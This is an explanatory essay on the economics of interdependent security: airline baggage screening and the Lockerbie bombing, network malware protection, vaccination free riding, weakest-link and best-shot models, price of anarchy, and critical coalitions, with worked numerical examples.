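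Kunreuther and Heal also proved that identical airlines must all make the same choice in equilibrium. Suppose nine of ten airlines screen, and each finds it worthwhile even though the tenth doesn't. Screening would be worth even more to the tenth, because all the other airlines screen, so it would screen too. If screening costs 95, an airline in this group gains from it only when at least seven of the other nine screen.

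### Computer networks

A bomb can destroy only one plane, whereas malware copies itself and can harm every machine it reaches. In the network version of the model, each unprotected computer therefore poses the full transfer risk *q* to every other computer, with no division by *n* − 1. The external loss on a protected machine when none of the others has protection is:

*X* = *L* × (1 − (1 − *q*)^(*n* − 1))

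The critical cost is still *p*(*L* − *X*), but it now falls quickly as the network grows. With *p* = 0.1, *q* = 0.2 and *L* = 1,000:

| Number of parties | Critical cost, airlines | Critical cost, computers | Highest cost at which all computers gain if all invest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80 | 80 | 280 |
| 5 | 81.5 | 41.0 | 631 |
| 10 | 81.7 | 13.4 | 879 |
| 50 | 81.8 | 0.002 | 1,000 |

In a network of ten machines, the owners would all gain if each bought protection costing as much as 879, but an owner who expects the others to do nothing will pay no more than 13.4. In a network of fifty, that owner would buy protection only if it were almost free.

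The April version concludes from this that protecting a computer can never be a dominant strategy if it costs anything. That is true only in the limit as the number of machines goes to infinity. In the network of ten machines, protection that costs 10 is a dominant strategy. The December version limits the claim accordingly.

The table also exaggerates the fall because it uses the airline example's values for both cases. An airline can pass on more bombs than explode on its own planes, so *q* can exceed *p*. A computer must be infected before it can infect others, so the December version requires *q* to be no larger than *p*. With both at 0.1, the critical cost for ten computers is 38.7, still less than half the figure of about 90 for ten airlines with the same risks. Fire lies between the two cases because its reach is limited.

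### The bag on Pan Am 103

Pan Am flight 103 exploded over Lockerbie, Scotland, on 21 December 1988, killing all 259 people on board and 11 on the ground. Kunreuther and Heal used it as their real example of a bomb that one airline accepted and that exploded on another airline's plane. The case broadly fits, but they got several details wrong.

*You Only Die Once* says the bomb started at Gozo, a small island north of Malta, and moved to Pan Am in London. It also says airlines never screen each other's bags because of the cost and logistics. In the December 2002 paper, Kunreuther and Heal wrote that nobody inspected the suitcase at Frankfurt or Heathrow.

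The judges at the criminal trial heard evidence about all three airports. In the High Court of Justiciary's *Her Majesty's Advocate v Abdelbaset Ali Mohmed Al Megrahi*, they concluded that the suitcase left Luqa, Malta's main airport, on an Air Malta flight to Frankfurt. There it moved to a Pan Am feeder flight to London, where staff transferred it to flight 103. The bag therefore changed airlines in Frankfurt and only moved between Pan Am planes in London.

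Pan Am did screen bags from other airlines. By 1988 it was x-raying them at Frankfurt and Heathrow. According to records, its Frankfurt staff x-rayed a batch that should have included the suitcase with the bomb, which was hidden in a radio-cassette player. The x-ray operator had received little training and had taught himself to recognise electrical equipment, and the judges accepted evidence that training at the security firm, a Pan Am affiliate, was poor. At Heathrow, staff loaded bags from the feeder flight into a container beside the plane and drove it straight to flight 103. The judges mentioned no second x-ray for those bags, so Kunreuther and Heal may be right that they were not screened at Heathrow.

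Pan Am had also decided not to check that passengers connecting from other airlines had boarded along with their bags, though its Frankfurt staff did this for passengers who checked in there. In March 1988 a regional head of security asked the company's New York office whether staff should do the same for connecting passengers, given that they now had x-ray machines. The office replied emphatically that they should not, and that if staff had x-rayed a bag, the plane should leave even if the bag's owner hadn't boarded. According to the High Court of Justiciary, nobody on the Air Malta flight had booked an onward journey to London or the United States. Matching bags to passengers would therefore probably have exposed the suitcase, though the judges noted that gate staff didn't know about connecting passengers until they turned up.

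This decision was central to the lawsuits that victims' families brought in the United States. The Second Circuit's *In re Air Disaster at Lockerbie Scotland on Dec. 21, 1988* recounts the families' argument that American rules required Pan Am to match bags to passengers and to search any unaccompanied bag by hand. Pan Am replied that it had x-rayed the bags, and wanted to show that the regulator had orally waived the requirement and that British rules allowed x-rays instead. The trial judge excluded that evidence, and in 1992 the jury found that Pan Am's wilful misconduct had helped cause the disaster.

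*You Only Die Once* presumes that the attackers chose Malta because its security was weak, but the trial judges described that security as "relatively elaborate". Soldiers guarded the doors to the restricted area and tested bags with an explosives detector, and loaders checked that the number of bags matched the number passengers had handed in. The detector would not normally have picked up Semtex, the plastic explosive that chemical traces pointed to. Even so, nobody could explain how the suitcase got onto the plane, and the judges called this a major difficulty for the prosecution. They relied partly on Frankfurt's baggage records, from which they inferred that an unaccompanied bag had come off the Air Malta flight.

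The defence argued for a different route, citing a Heathrow baggage handler who remembered a similar brown, hard-sided suitcase in the container before the Frankfurt flight arrived. If that case held the bomb, no bag from Malta was involved. The judges rejected this theory, and five appeal judges upheld the conviction in 2002 (The Christian Science Monitor's *Conviction of Lockerbie bomber upheld*). More evidence may emerge at the US trial of another Libyan suspect, due to start in January 2027 (ABC News' *US judge eyes January trial date for Libyan man*, 2026).

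If the trial judges were right, the case shows that a bomb can pass from one airline to another, but it is poor evidence for the incentive in the model. Malta's airport and Pan Am both had screening, which failed, and Pan Am had chosen not to make a further check that it could have made itself.

### How airports treat transferred bags today

Governments have since taken most of this choice away from airlines. Congress required American carriers to have a programme for screening all checked bags by early 2002, as the April version of Kunreuther and Heal's paper noted. The international standard, Annex 17 to the Chicago Convention on civil aviation, obliges states to ensure that hold bags are screened before loading, including bags transferred from another flight.

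The standard lets a state exempt a transferred bag from a second screening if the state has a system for confirming that the first airport screened the bag and that nobody could have tampered with it since. At Heathrow in 1988, an unguarded conveyor belt carried bags from other airlines into the sorting shed, so someone could have tampered with a bag even if the first airport had screened it perfectly.

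Under the European Union's "one-stop security" policy, bags arriving from another EU airport can transfer to a connecting flight without a second screening. The same applies to bags from some other countries whose standards the EU recognises as equivalent, including the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Singapore.

The United States has been slower to accept other countries' screening. Passengers connecting from abroad normally collect their bags at their first American airport, take them through customs and hand them back to be screened again. Passengers from certain airports, such as Dublin, can skip this because American officers clear them before departure. In late 2022 Congress authorised a trial of one-stop screening with up to six foreign airports, and some passengers from Heathrow began using it in 2025.

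Screening bags a second time removes the edge between the two flights, but it requires more equipment and longer connections. Accepting another country's screening avoids this but keeps the edge, so the second flight's safety depends on how well the other country screened the bags. The interdependence that Kunreuther and Heal described still exists, but it is now mainly between governments, which choose how strictly to screen and whose screening to trust.

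### Which assumptions matter most?

The bad equilibrium depends on the assumption that an airline can't screen transferred bags. Suppose an airline can screen its own bags for 95, as before, and the bags it receives for another 95. If B screens nothing, A can now make itself completely safe for 190, which is better than losing 280, so "neither screens" is no longer an equilibrium. Once A is screening, B no longer receives bombs from A, so B does better to screen its own bags for 95 than to lose 100. A can then stop checking the bags it gets from B, and both end up paying 95. With these numbers, the bad equilibrium disappears whenever the extra check costs less than 185.

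In 2002 Kunreuther and Heal believed that only El Al, Israel's national airline, screened bags from other carriers. But Pan Am had x-ray machines that could do this in 1988, at least at some airports. Whether their assumption was reasonable depends on how much money and time a good check would have taken, and they gave no figures for either.

Now suppose that screening finds only four bombs in five, whichever plane they are heading for. Screening then saves A an expected 64 if B doesn't screen and about 77 if B does. Since it costs 95, neither airline will screen, whatever it expects the other to do. Yet both would be better off if both screened, because each would pay 95 and expect to lose another 59, a total of 154 instead of 280. Imperfect screening therefore turns the coordination problem into a prisoner's dilemma.

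The model assumes that airlines are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about average losses. Real companies may be more cautious about a loss that could ruin them. How much this caution raises the amount they would pay for screening depends on what the other airline does. Suppose each airline has wealth of 1,500 and logarithmic utility, meaning that losing half its wealth is equally bad whether it starts with 1,500 or 500. If the other airline screens, an airline would pay up to 156 for screening, compared with 100 if it were risk-neutral. If the other doesn't screen, it would pay up to 89, compared with 80.

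The reason is that a cautious airline will pay extra to be completely safe, and screening makes it completely safe only if the other airline screens too. Otherwise it still faces a 20 per cent chance of an explosion, after which it would badly miss the money it had spent on screening. For an airline with wealth of only 1,100, the two figures are 235 and 53. Caution can therefore make an airline *less* willing to screen alone, and it widens the range of costs with two equilibria. (Limited liability works in the opposite direction from caution. Shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth, so they have less reason to worry about losses beyond that point.)

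If screening costs differ enough between airlines, one can screen while another doesn't. With the numbers above, this happens when screening costs one airline less than 80 and the other more than 100. When airlines differ, a few important ones can also change what the rest do.

The neighbour's choice affects the decision because the loss can happen only once. If losses add up, so that a second does as much damage as the first, that choice no longer matters. Heal and Kunreuther (2002), in *You Can Only Die Once*, gave acid rain as an example of losses that add up, and contrasted it with nuclear reactors, where a second meltdown would do two neighbouring countries no more harm than the first had already done.

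A large airline has hundreds of planes, so two bombs could easily cause two losses by destroying two planes. The airline problem resembles the reactor problem only if both bombs are on the same plane or the first explosion ruins the company. Kunreuther and Heal were partly thinking of ruin, since they blamed the bombing for Pan Am's collapse. They also argued that explosions are so rare that nobody can reasonably consider more than one.

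But the rarity of bombings weakens this mechanism. If B doesn't screen, the value of A's screening falls by the fraction *q*, the chance that B passes a bomb to A. That reduction is large in the paper's example only because *q* is set at 0.2. Suppose instead that an unscreened airline has a bomb explode on its own plane once in 10 million trips and passes one to the other airline twice in 10 million, and that each explosion costs $1 billion. Screening is then worth $100 a trip to A if B screens, and only two thousandths of a cent less if B doesn't. The range of screening costs with two equilibria almost disappears, but the airlines still face a prisoner's dilemma when screening costs between $100 and about $300 a trip.

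At realistic risks, B's failure to screen gives A almost no reason to stop screening. A better explanation from the model for why an airline declines to screen is that it pays the whole cost while other airlines get much of the benefit. If we assume one bomb would end the company and add up the risk over many years, B's choice has a larger effect on A, but probably still a small one.

Computer networks are different because each machine faces a risk from all of the others. If *q* is one in a thousand, a second airline that doesn't screen lowers the value of A's system by 0.1 per cent. With the same *q*, protecting one computer in a network of a thousand unprotected ones is worth only 37 per cent of what it would be if all the others were safe.

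## When does a neighbour's protection encourage mine, and when does it replace it?

A sprinkler is worth 200 to Anna if Ben has one and 180 if he doesn't, so his protection encourages hers. Economists call such choices strategic complements. Protective measures are strategic substitutes when one party's protection makes the others' less valuable, so the others cut back. *Interdependent Security Games in the Stackelberg Style* (Huang, Naghizadeh and Liu, 2023) gives a simple case of substitution, in which a firm wants a certain amount of protection in total, counts part of its neighbour's effort towards that amount, and provides only the rest itself.

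In the same two flats, one owner's protection can either encourage or replace the other's, depending on which fires it stops. Suppose Anna could buy a system that protects her flat from every fire, wherever it starts. If Ben has no system, hers saves her the full 280 she would otherwise expect to lose. If Ben has one, his fires no longer reach her, so hers saves only 200. At a price of 240, each owner wants the system only if the other goes without, so in equilibrium exactly one of them buys it. This also gives the pair their lowest total cost, 440, compared with 480 if both buy and 560 if neither does. At prices above 280, neither owner buys, although up to a price of 360 the two would lose less in total if one of them did.

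Kunreuther and Heal's general model from 2004 covers both cases. As Laszka and colleagues summarise it, the critical cost (the most that protection can cost and still be worth buying) rises with the number of protected parties if protection leaves them exposed to others, as with baggage screening. It falls if protection is complete, as with a perfect vaccine.

Most real defences lie somewhere in between. Suppose Anna's system stops all her own fires but only some of those that spread from Ben's. With these numbers, the systems are complements if they stop less than a fifth of the fires from next door, and substitutes if they stop more. This threshold equals *p*, Anna's direct risk, which would realistically be tiny. If *p* were one in a thousand, stopping just over 0.1 per cent of the fires from Ben's would make the systems substitutes. For a thousand linked computers, with *p* and *q* both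 one in a thousand, the threshold is about 0.17 per cent.

In these models, careless neighbours therefore discourage a node from protecting itself only when its protection does almost nothing against the threats they pass on. Such cases exist, as when NotPetya spread to patched computers. But a defence that stops even a modest share of those threats is usually worth more when the neighbours are careless.

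### Why identical people split over vaccination

As more people get an effective vaccine, everyone else becomes less likely to catch the disease and has less reason to get vaccinated. According to *Optimal H1N1 vaccination strategies based on self-interest versus group interest*, this is why universal vaccination can't be a Nash equilibrium. If everyone else had the vaccine, one person could skip it, avoid the cost and the side effects, and still be safe.

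A worked example shows where people stop. Suppose each case of a disease would infect two other people if nobody were immune. Catching it costs a person 1,000, and getting vaccinated costs 200 in time and side effects. The vaccine works perfectly. In the standard epidemic model, if a share *s* of people are unvaccinated, each of them catches the disease with probability *r*, where:

*r* = 1 − e^(−2*sr*)

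If nobody gets vaccinated, *r* is about 80 per cent and the vaccine costs much less than going without it. As more people get vaccinated, *r* falls, reaching 20 per cent when 44 per cent of people are vaccinated. Going without then costs 200 on average, the same as the vaccine, so nobody gains by switching. If fewer people were vaccinated, some of the rest would want the vaccine, and if more were, some would regret getting it. The population therefore splits into vaccinated and unvaccinated groups, even though everyone has the same risks and preferences.

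For the population as a whole, the best vaccination level is 50 per cent, at which the disease can't take off. Vaccinating another 6 per cent of people would reach that level and cut the average cost from 200 to 100, but none of them has a reason to volunteer, because most of the benefit would go to others.

The 44 per cent figure isn't a forecast of what real people would do. The review *Free Riding in Healthcare Through a Game-Theoretic Lens* found support for free riding as a motive, but also found that trust, social norms, misinformation and mandates shape people's decisions.

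*The Vaccination Game* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2005) showed that an imperfect vaccine can reverse the effect, making vaccination a strategic complement, much like airline security. For example, a vaccine might cut the chance of infection from 50 to 25 per cent for each contact with an infected person. Someone who meets ten infected people will probably catch the disease either way, so the vaccine lowers their risk by less than 6 percentage points. For someone who meets two, it lowers the risk by 31 points. When the disease is widespread, vaccinating other people therefore makes the vaccine more useful to people who are still unvaccinated, but once the disease is rare, further vaccination makes it less useful again.

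### Three rules for combining efforts

Economists had traditionally assumed that the amount of a shared good is the sum of what individuals contribute. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that it can also depend on the smallest contribution or the largest. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied all three rules to the reliability of computer systems, and used city walls to explain them. Suppose that Anna and Ben now live behind a sea wall:

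- Under total effort, they build one wall together, and its height is the sum of what they build.
- Under weakest link, each builds one stretch of the wall, and the sea comes in over the lower stretch.
- Under best shot, each can build a complete wall, one behind the other, and only the higher one matters.

A flood would cost Anna 900 and Ben 1,600, and each unit of wall height costs 100 to build. With no wall a flood is certain, and a wall of height *x* reduces the chance to 1/(1 + *x*). A height of 1 halves the risk, and a height of 3 cuts it to a quarter.

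| Rule | If each decides alone | Total cost | What costs the two least | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | Ben builds 3, Anna nothing | 925 | They build 4 between them | 900 |
| Weakest link | Both build the same height, anywhere from 0 to 2 | 2,500 to 1,233 | Both build about 2.5 | 1,214 |
| Best shot | Ben builds 3 and Anna nothing, or Anna builds 2 and Ben nothing | 925 or 1,033 | One of them builds 4 | 900 |

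Under total effort, each unit Anna or Ben builds replaces one the other would have built. Alone, Anna would build 2 units and Ben would build 3, so once Ben has built 3, Anna has no reason to add any. Varian showed that the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost always does all the work, even if someone else could do it more cheaply. If Anna could build for 80 a unit, the pair would save money by having her build the whole wall, but Ben would still build it.

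Under weakest link, efforts are complements. Anything Ben builds above the height of Anna's stretch adds no protection, so each has reason to match the other, up to a height of 2, the most Anna is willing to build. Varian thought the highest of these equilibria was the natural one to expect, but if each expects the other to build nothing, neither will build.

Best shot has one equilibrium in which the party with most to gain does the work, as under total effort, and a second in which Anna builds 2 units of wall and Ben relies on her. Varian treated best shot as equivalent to total effort, which leaves out the second equilibrium. Under total effort, Ben would spend 100 to add one unit to Anna's wall, because it would save him 133. Under best shot, he would have to spend 300 on a new wall to get the same saving.

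The order of decisions matters too. Under total effort, if Ben can commit first, he will build nothing, knowing that Anna will then build 2. His expected total cost falls from 700 to 533, but the pair's rises from 925 to 1,033. Varian advised having the party with the lower benefit-cost ratio go first. Under weakest link, taking turns helps because whoever goes first can safely build 2 and expect the other to match it.

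### The price of anarchy

The "price of anarchy" measures how much separate decisions raise the total cost. *Closing the Price of Anarchy Gap in the Interdependent Security Game* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2013) defines it as the total cost at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost, so a value of 1 means that nothing is lost. For the sea wall, it is 1.03 under total effort, 1.15 under best shot and 2.06 under weakest link. In the vaccination example, it is 2.

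Under total effort, the loss grows with the number of people, because the wall stays the same height while more people depend on it. With a hundred people in Anna's position, the wall's height would still be 2, although the best height would be 29, and the price of anarchy would be about 5.

Under weakest link, Varian found that identical parties can reach the best outcome however many there are. But each has to trust all the others to protect themselves, and Grossklags, Christin and Chuang (2008), in *Secure or Insure?*, showed that this trust is fragile in a large group. Suppose an attack would cost each party 100 on average, and protection costs 60 but stops the attack only if everyone has it. If each party thinks that any other has a 1 per cent chance of failing to protect itself, protection is just worth buying in a group of 51 but not in a group of 52.

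In the model by Grossklags and colleagues, parties can also reduce their own losses without relying on anyone, for instance by keeping backups. If backups that fully cover the loss cost 70 in this example, a party will choose them over matching the group's protection whenever the weakest member provides less than three-quarters of full protection. Backups limit the damage when cooperation fails, but make it easier for parties to stop cooperating.

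Grossklags and colleagues concluded that best shot has no equilibrium that includes protection, because players who all react at the same moment will keep switching between everyone protecting and nobody protecting. Under their own payoffs, however, it is stable for one party to protect and the rest to rely on it, provided that protection costs that party less than the expected loss and less than insurance. The difficulty is agreeing who should protect. With the same loss of 100 and protection cost of 60, two identical parties with no way to agree could each protect with a probability of 40 per cent. Neither would protect 36 per cent of the time, and their expected total cost would be 120, compared with 60 if only one protected.

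Laboratory evidence supports the broad pattern. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, predicted that free riding would be least common under weakest link and most common under best shot, and their experiments strongly confirmed this. But their participants moved in turn, which is when weakest link works best in theory, so the result is weaker evidence about large networks whose members can't see what the others have done.

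### Parties that touch only some of the others

Under all three rules, every party affects every other. In a real network, a firm depends mainly on its own suppliers and customers. Its position in the network can matter as much as the cost of protection.

In the "inoculation game", which Laszka and colleagues describe, an infection starts at a random node and spreads along every edge, stopping only at protected nodes. Suppose 100 computers form a star, with a hub linked to 99 others that have no other links. Infection costs an owner 1,000 and protection costs 495. Protecting only the hub gives the lowest total cost, 1,485, because no infection can then spread and each of the other owners expects to lose only 10.

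But the owners can also get stuck with 51 of the outer computers protected and the hub unprotected. The hub and the other 48 computers then form a group of 49 that can infect each other, so each owner in the group expects to lose 490. Protection costs 495, so none of them buys it, even though protecting the hub would save each of the 48 others 480. The 51 protected owners keep their protection because any one of them who dropped it would join the group and expect to lose 500. The total cost is 49,255, about 33 times the minimum.

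Researchers have proved several general results about the price of anarchy:

- Naghizadeh and Liu showed that it is always above 1 under total effort when parties have different costs and each extra unit of effort helps less than the one before.
- In the inoculation game it can grow in proportion to the number of parties. If an infection can travel only one edge and the parties are otherwise alike, it can't exceed one plus the largest number of links that any party has.
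- In a version of total effort where some neighbours matter more than others, it can't exceed one plus the combined benefit that any party's effort brings to others, relative to what it brings that party. If a firm's spending helps each of four neighbours half as much as it helps the firm itself, and no other firm has more influence, the limit is 3 (assuming equal costs).

The last two results, which Laszka and colleagues collected from other researchers, concern worst cases. The star has both a cheap equilibrium and an expensive one, and the price of anarchy doesn't show which is more likely. The models also assume that the threat stays the same whatever the parties do. An attacker who looks for the easiest target can instead push the parties into spending too much.

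### When an infection dies out

Computers can be cleaned and then catch the same infection again. In the standard model of this, called SIS (for susceptible, infected, susceptible), an infected node passes the infection along each edge at a rate β and recovers at a rate δ. The infection dies out if:

β/δ < 1/λ

Here λ is the largest eigenvalue of the network's adjacency matrix, a table with a 1 for each pair of linked nodes and a 0 for every other pair. If every node has a positive score, and its neighbours' scores always add up to the same multiple of its own, that multiple is λ.

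In a ring, every node has two neighbours. If every node has a score of 1, each node's neighbours have scores that add up to 2, so λ is 2 and the threshold is 0.5, however large the ring. In a star with 100 outer nodes, suppose the hub has a score of 10 and each outer node has a score of 1. The neighbours' scores add up to 10 for an outer node, whose only neighbour is the hub, and to 100 for the hub. Both totals are ten times the node's own score, so λ is 10 (the square root of the number of outer nodes) and the threshold is 0.1.

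The number of links is a poor guide to how easily a network can sustain an infection. A ring and a star of 101 nodes have almost the same number of links, but the star's threshold is five times lower. Suppose β/δ is 0.2. In the ring, the infection dies out. In the star, an infected hub infects up to about 20 outer nodes before it recovers, and each of those has roughly a one in five chance of reinfecting it. That gives an average of about four transmissions back to the hub for each recovery, so the infection keeps coming back.

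The infection dies out quickly below the threshold, but it may still die out above it. In simulations of a very long ring, the true turning point is a ratio of about 1.65, more than three times the threshold. Even in the star, the infection would eventually die out by chance, though this could take a very long time.

According to Laszka and colleagues, Omic and others proved in 2009 that computer owners won't bring the infection below the threshold on their own if each chooses how much to spend on faster recovery. As with vaccination, if the infection were gone, each owner could save money by spending less. In a 2013 model by Theodorakopoulos and others, in which owners can switch protection on and off, the infection was more common when owners learned its level faster. One likely explanation is that well-informed owners drop their protection as soon as the danger begins to fade.

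### More links, more investment and more cascades

*Interdependent Security with Strategic Agents and Cascades of Infection* (La, 2015) examines whether a better-connected network protects itself better. It studies a very large network of firms that differ in how many links they have. Each firm can pay for protection, buy insurance or do nothing. Attackers strike firms directly, and infections can then spread from neighbour to neighbour.

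La proved that firms protect themselves only if they have at least a certain number of links. In his numerical results, more firms tended to invest in protection as the average number of links rose. Yet the chance that one infected firm would set off a large cascade also rose, at least for some settings.

La thought free riding was the probable cause, but he didn't prove it. When the best-connected firms protect themselves, firms with slightly fewer links feel safer and choose not to. As the whole network becomes better connected, the number of links at which firms start to pay for protection tends to rise. The unprotected firms then have more links than before, so an infection that reaches one of them can travel further.

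The result differs from an influential model by the sociologist Duncan Watts, in which very dense networks become stable again. In Watts's model, a node fails only when a large enough fraction of its neighbours have failed, so a single failure matters less to a node with many neighbours. Nodes also can't choose whether to protect themselves. Watts's assumption about how nodes fail may suit a bank that can absorb the failure of one borrower in fifty, but a computer can catch malware from just one infected neighbour.

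La also proved an upper limit on the price of anarchy, and some networks reach it. The limit depends on the average number of links and in many cases rises more than proportionally with it. Separate decisions can therefore be much more wasteful in a dense network than in a sparse one, even though more firms invest.

A later paper, *Internalization of Externalities in Interdependent Security* (La, 2017), seems to find the opposite. In its model, firms choose how much to spend on security, and a firm with a fixed number of links suffers fewer attacks as the rest of the network becomes better connected. The two results are compatible. A firm with five links benefits when its neighbours gain links, because those neighbours then have more reason to protect themselves. But when the average number of links rises, fewer firms have five links and more have ten, and the firms with ten face more danger.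 The later paper also measures attacks on a single firm rather than the chance of a large cascade.

Both papers model average behaviour instead of individual firms in a specific network. The 2015 paper also assumes that a firm's neighbours are rarely linked to each other, which may not hold for suppliers in the same industry. Both papers concern firms that decide separately, and a single defender of the whole network may respond differently to extra links.

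### Predicting equilibria with a neural network

To work out what each party in a particular network will do, a program usually starts with a guess, then recalculates each party's best response to its neighbours until nothing changes. *BRAID*, published in August 2026, replaces this with a neural network trained on thousands of solved games. The neural network's internal steps imitate the repeated recalculation, but the number of steps is fixed.

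In the simplest games that *BRAID* solves, a firm wants a certain total of protection, which depends on its costs, and provides whatever its neighbours' help doesn't cover. For example, a firm that would provide 2 units alone provides only 1.33 if it has one identical neighbour and each gets half the benefit of the other's effort. The other games change how costs rise with effort, or how well a neighbour's effort can replace a firm's own.

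For each type of game and each network size, from 3 to 200 parties, the researchers generated 10,000 random networks and kept 1,500 for testing. Predicted efforts were off by less than 0.5 per cent in the two simpler types of game and by less than 2 per cent in the hardest. They also tested predictions of how efforts would change, which matter more to someone deciding where to offer a subsidy or cut a link. When a party's costs changed slightly, these predictions were off by 2 to 7 per cent. When the strength of a link changed, they were usually off by 11 to 17 per cent, and by up to 31 per cent in the hardest games.

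The headline speed-up of 43 times comes from running *BRAID* on a graphics card and the usual method on an ordinary processor. With both on the same processor, *BRAID* was 34 times faster for 3 parties and 5.5 times faster for 100. Since the usual method takes only about a tenth of a second, the gain matters mainly to people who need to solve many thousands of games.

The accuracy figures apply to a narrow set of cases. All the networks were random, without the large hubs that make a star vulnerable, and each network size needed its own trained model. The researchers redrew any game that the usual method couldn't solve. This has the same effect as discarding the game, although they argued that it avoids favouring easy games. In a separate timing test on the hardest type of game, the usual method failed to settle on a solution in 22 per cent of networks with 100 parties.

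The researchers also chose costs and links so that nearly every party would make some effort, because training on games where many parties made none had produced poor predictions of change. This leaves out the extreme free riding in Varian's model, where one party does everything. In all the games, a neighbour's effort replaces a party's own, and the equilibria the researchers checked were unique. When a neighbour's protection instead encourages a party's own, the same costs can produce two equilibria, as with baggage screening, and a program that gives only one answer would miss one of them.

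## Can investment by a few members lead the rest to follow?

When "everyone protects" and "nobody protects" are both equilibria, persuading every member at once would move a group from the second to the first, but sometimes persuading a few is enough. Heal and Kunreuther worked out when it is, using a model in which airlines differ in their screening costs, their direct risks and their chances of passing a bomb to each of the others. One airline may then have far more influence than another, whereas in a group of identical airlines, either any one of them can lead the rest to screen or none can.

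A critical coalition is a group whose decision to invest makes investment worthwhile for all the others. It is minimal if no smaller group within it would have the same effect. Critical coalitions can exist only where one party's investment in protection encourages others to invest, rather than substituting for their investment.

### One airline that brings in two others

Heal and Kunreuther's example has three airlines, and an explosion costs any of them 1,000. Airlines 1 and 2 are alike. Without screening, each has a 0.1 chance of loading a bomb that explodes on its own plane and a 0.1 chance of passing one on. Airline 3 has a 0.5 chance of passing one on. Each airline's transfers divide evenly between the other two, so airline 1 has a 0.05 chance of receiving a bomb from airline 2 and a 0.25 chance of receiving one from airline 3.

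Screening its own bags helps airline 1 only if no bomb arrives from elsewhere. Its critical cost is therefore 100, the expected loss from its own bags, multiplied by the chance that nothing arrives:

| Who else screens | Chance that no bomb arrives | Airline 1's critical cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.95 × 0.75 | 71.25 |
| Only airline 2 | 0.75 | 75 |
| Only airline 3 | 0.95 | 95 |
| Both | 1 | 100 |

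Heal and Kunreuther's figure of 90 in the third row would be right if airline 2 sent all its bombs to airline 1, but in the first row they split the bombs between the other two airlines.

Suppose airlines 1 and 2 each have to pay 85 to screen. If airline 3 doesn't screen, neither of them will, because screening is worth less than 85 to each of them even when the other screens. Once airline 3 screens, screening is worth at least 95 to each, so both screen whatever the other does. The expected cost to each falls from about 359 to 85. Airline 3 is therefore a critical coalition by itself. Airline 2 has much less influence, since its screening raises airline 1's critical cost by less than 4.

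The other airlines can also follow one at a time. Suppose screening costs 85 for airline 1 and 97 for airline 2. When airline 3 starts to screen, airline 1 joins, but airline 2 doesn't, because its cost is above the critical cost of 95. Airline 1's screening then raises airline 2's critical cost to 100, and airline 2 joins too. This kind of chain breaks easily. If airline 1's cost were 96 instead of 85, neither would start screening, although each would screen if the other did.

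In a computer network, one infection can spread to every other machine, so the risk it passes on isn't split among them. With the same probabilities, protecting the first computer is worth 45 to its owner if no other computer is protected and 90 if only the third is. Protecting the third can therefore change the other owners' decisions whenever protection costs between 45 and 90, compared with 71 to 95 for the airline.

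### Will the leader carry on?

Heal and Kunreuther didn't specify airline 3's screening cost or direct risk, requiring only that it wouldn't screen unprompted. Whether a temporary push is enough depends on both. Suppose airline 3's direct risk is also 0.1. Screening is then worth about 90 to it while the others don't screen and 100 once they do. If screening costs it 95, someone has to push it to start, but it will gain by continuing once the others have joined. If screening costs it 120, it will stop as soon as the pressure ends, and the others will stop as well.

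Airline 3 would gain by leading, even at a cost of 120. If nobody screens, it expects to lose about 188, whereas if it screens and the others follow, it pays 120 and loses nothing. It would volunteer if it could commit itself visibly and irreversibly before the others chose. Going first gives the riskiest party a reason to do its share here, whereas in Varian's model of total effort it let Ben leave the work to Anna. The basic model rules out going first because all the airlines choose at the same time.

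### Whom to persuade first

If each party spreads its risk evenly over all the others, a coalition of a given size has the largest effect when it contains the parties that impose the most risk. Heal and Kunreuther concluded that a minimal critical coalition must consist of these parties. For example, if one party exposes each of the others to a 25 per cent risk, removing that risk raises everybody else's critical cost by a third. If the risk is 5 per cent, removing it raises their critical cost by only about 5 per cent.

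They thought an even spread of risk was implausible for airlines but realistic for computer networks and for companies in which one division can bankrupt the rest. Their example of such a company was Barings, a British bank that collapsed because of one trader in its Singapore branch. Where the spread is uneven, the total risk a party poses to others is a poorer guide, because it may all fall on one neighbour.

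Their proof also overlooks parties that will never follow. Take three airlines that each expect to lose 100 from their own bags:

| | Risk it passes to each of the others | Cost of screening | Critical cost if nobody else screens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline A | 0.3 | 88 | 85.5 |
| Airline B | 0.1 | 68 | 66.5 |
| Airline C | 0.05 | 150 | 63 |

Nobody screens at first. Airline C imposes the least risk, but screening costs it more than it could ever save, so every critical coalition has to include it. It is also a critical coalition by itself, because its screening would raise the critical costs of A and B to 90 and 70, just enough for both to screen too. The rule does hold if the parties differ only in how much risk they pass on. Heal and Kunreuther pointed out elsewhere in their paper that someone has to push the parties that would never choose to invest, but their proof doesn't account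 for this.

It may not matter much if a party like C stays out. Persuading A alone would bring in B and cut the three airlines' total expected cost from 1,065 to 356. Making C screen as well would reduce it only to 306. A group that tries to recruit everyone may put most of its effort into members whose participation adds little.

### A simulation with real airline routes

In *Algorithms for Interdependent Security Games*, the computer scientists Kearns and Ortiz applied the model to 35,362 airline reservations made on 26 August 2002, covering 122 carriers. The records show which passengers would change from one carrier to another. Kearns and Ortiz had no data on bags, so they assumed that bags moved with passengers, and set the risk that one carrier posed to another in proportion to the number of passengers it transferred to the other.

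The data did not cover the danger of a bomb or the cost of screening, so Kearns and Ortiz assumed that every carrier had a 1 per cent direct risk and that screening cost 0.9 per cent of the loss from an explosion. In the simulation, each carrier started with a random level of investment between zero and full, then repeatedly adjusted it in whichever direction lowered its own expected cost.

The smaller carriers, from about the 34th busiest down, quickly moved to full investment. Those ranked from about 14th to 33rd moved more slowly and could end up investing fully or not at all. The 13 busiest soon stopped investing because they received so many bags from others. Kearns and Ortiz then ran the simulation again with the three busiest carriers fixed at full investment. This time all the others ended up investing fully, wherever they started, but at different times. The fifth busiest, for example,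 first settled on no investment and switched only after several others had.

This simulation uses real routes, but the carriers' incentives come from assumed numbers. Because screening costs 90 per cent of the expected loss from a carrier's own bags, a carrier refuses to screen only if it has at least a 10 per cent chance of receiving a bomb from another carrier. The busiest carriers must therefore have faced at least ten times as much risk from other carriers' bags as from their own.

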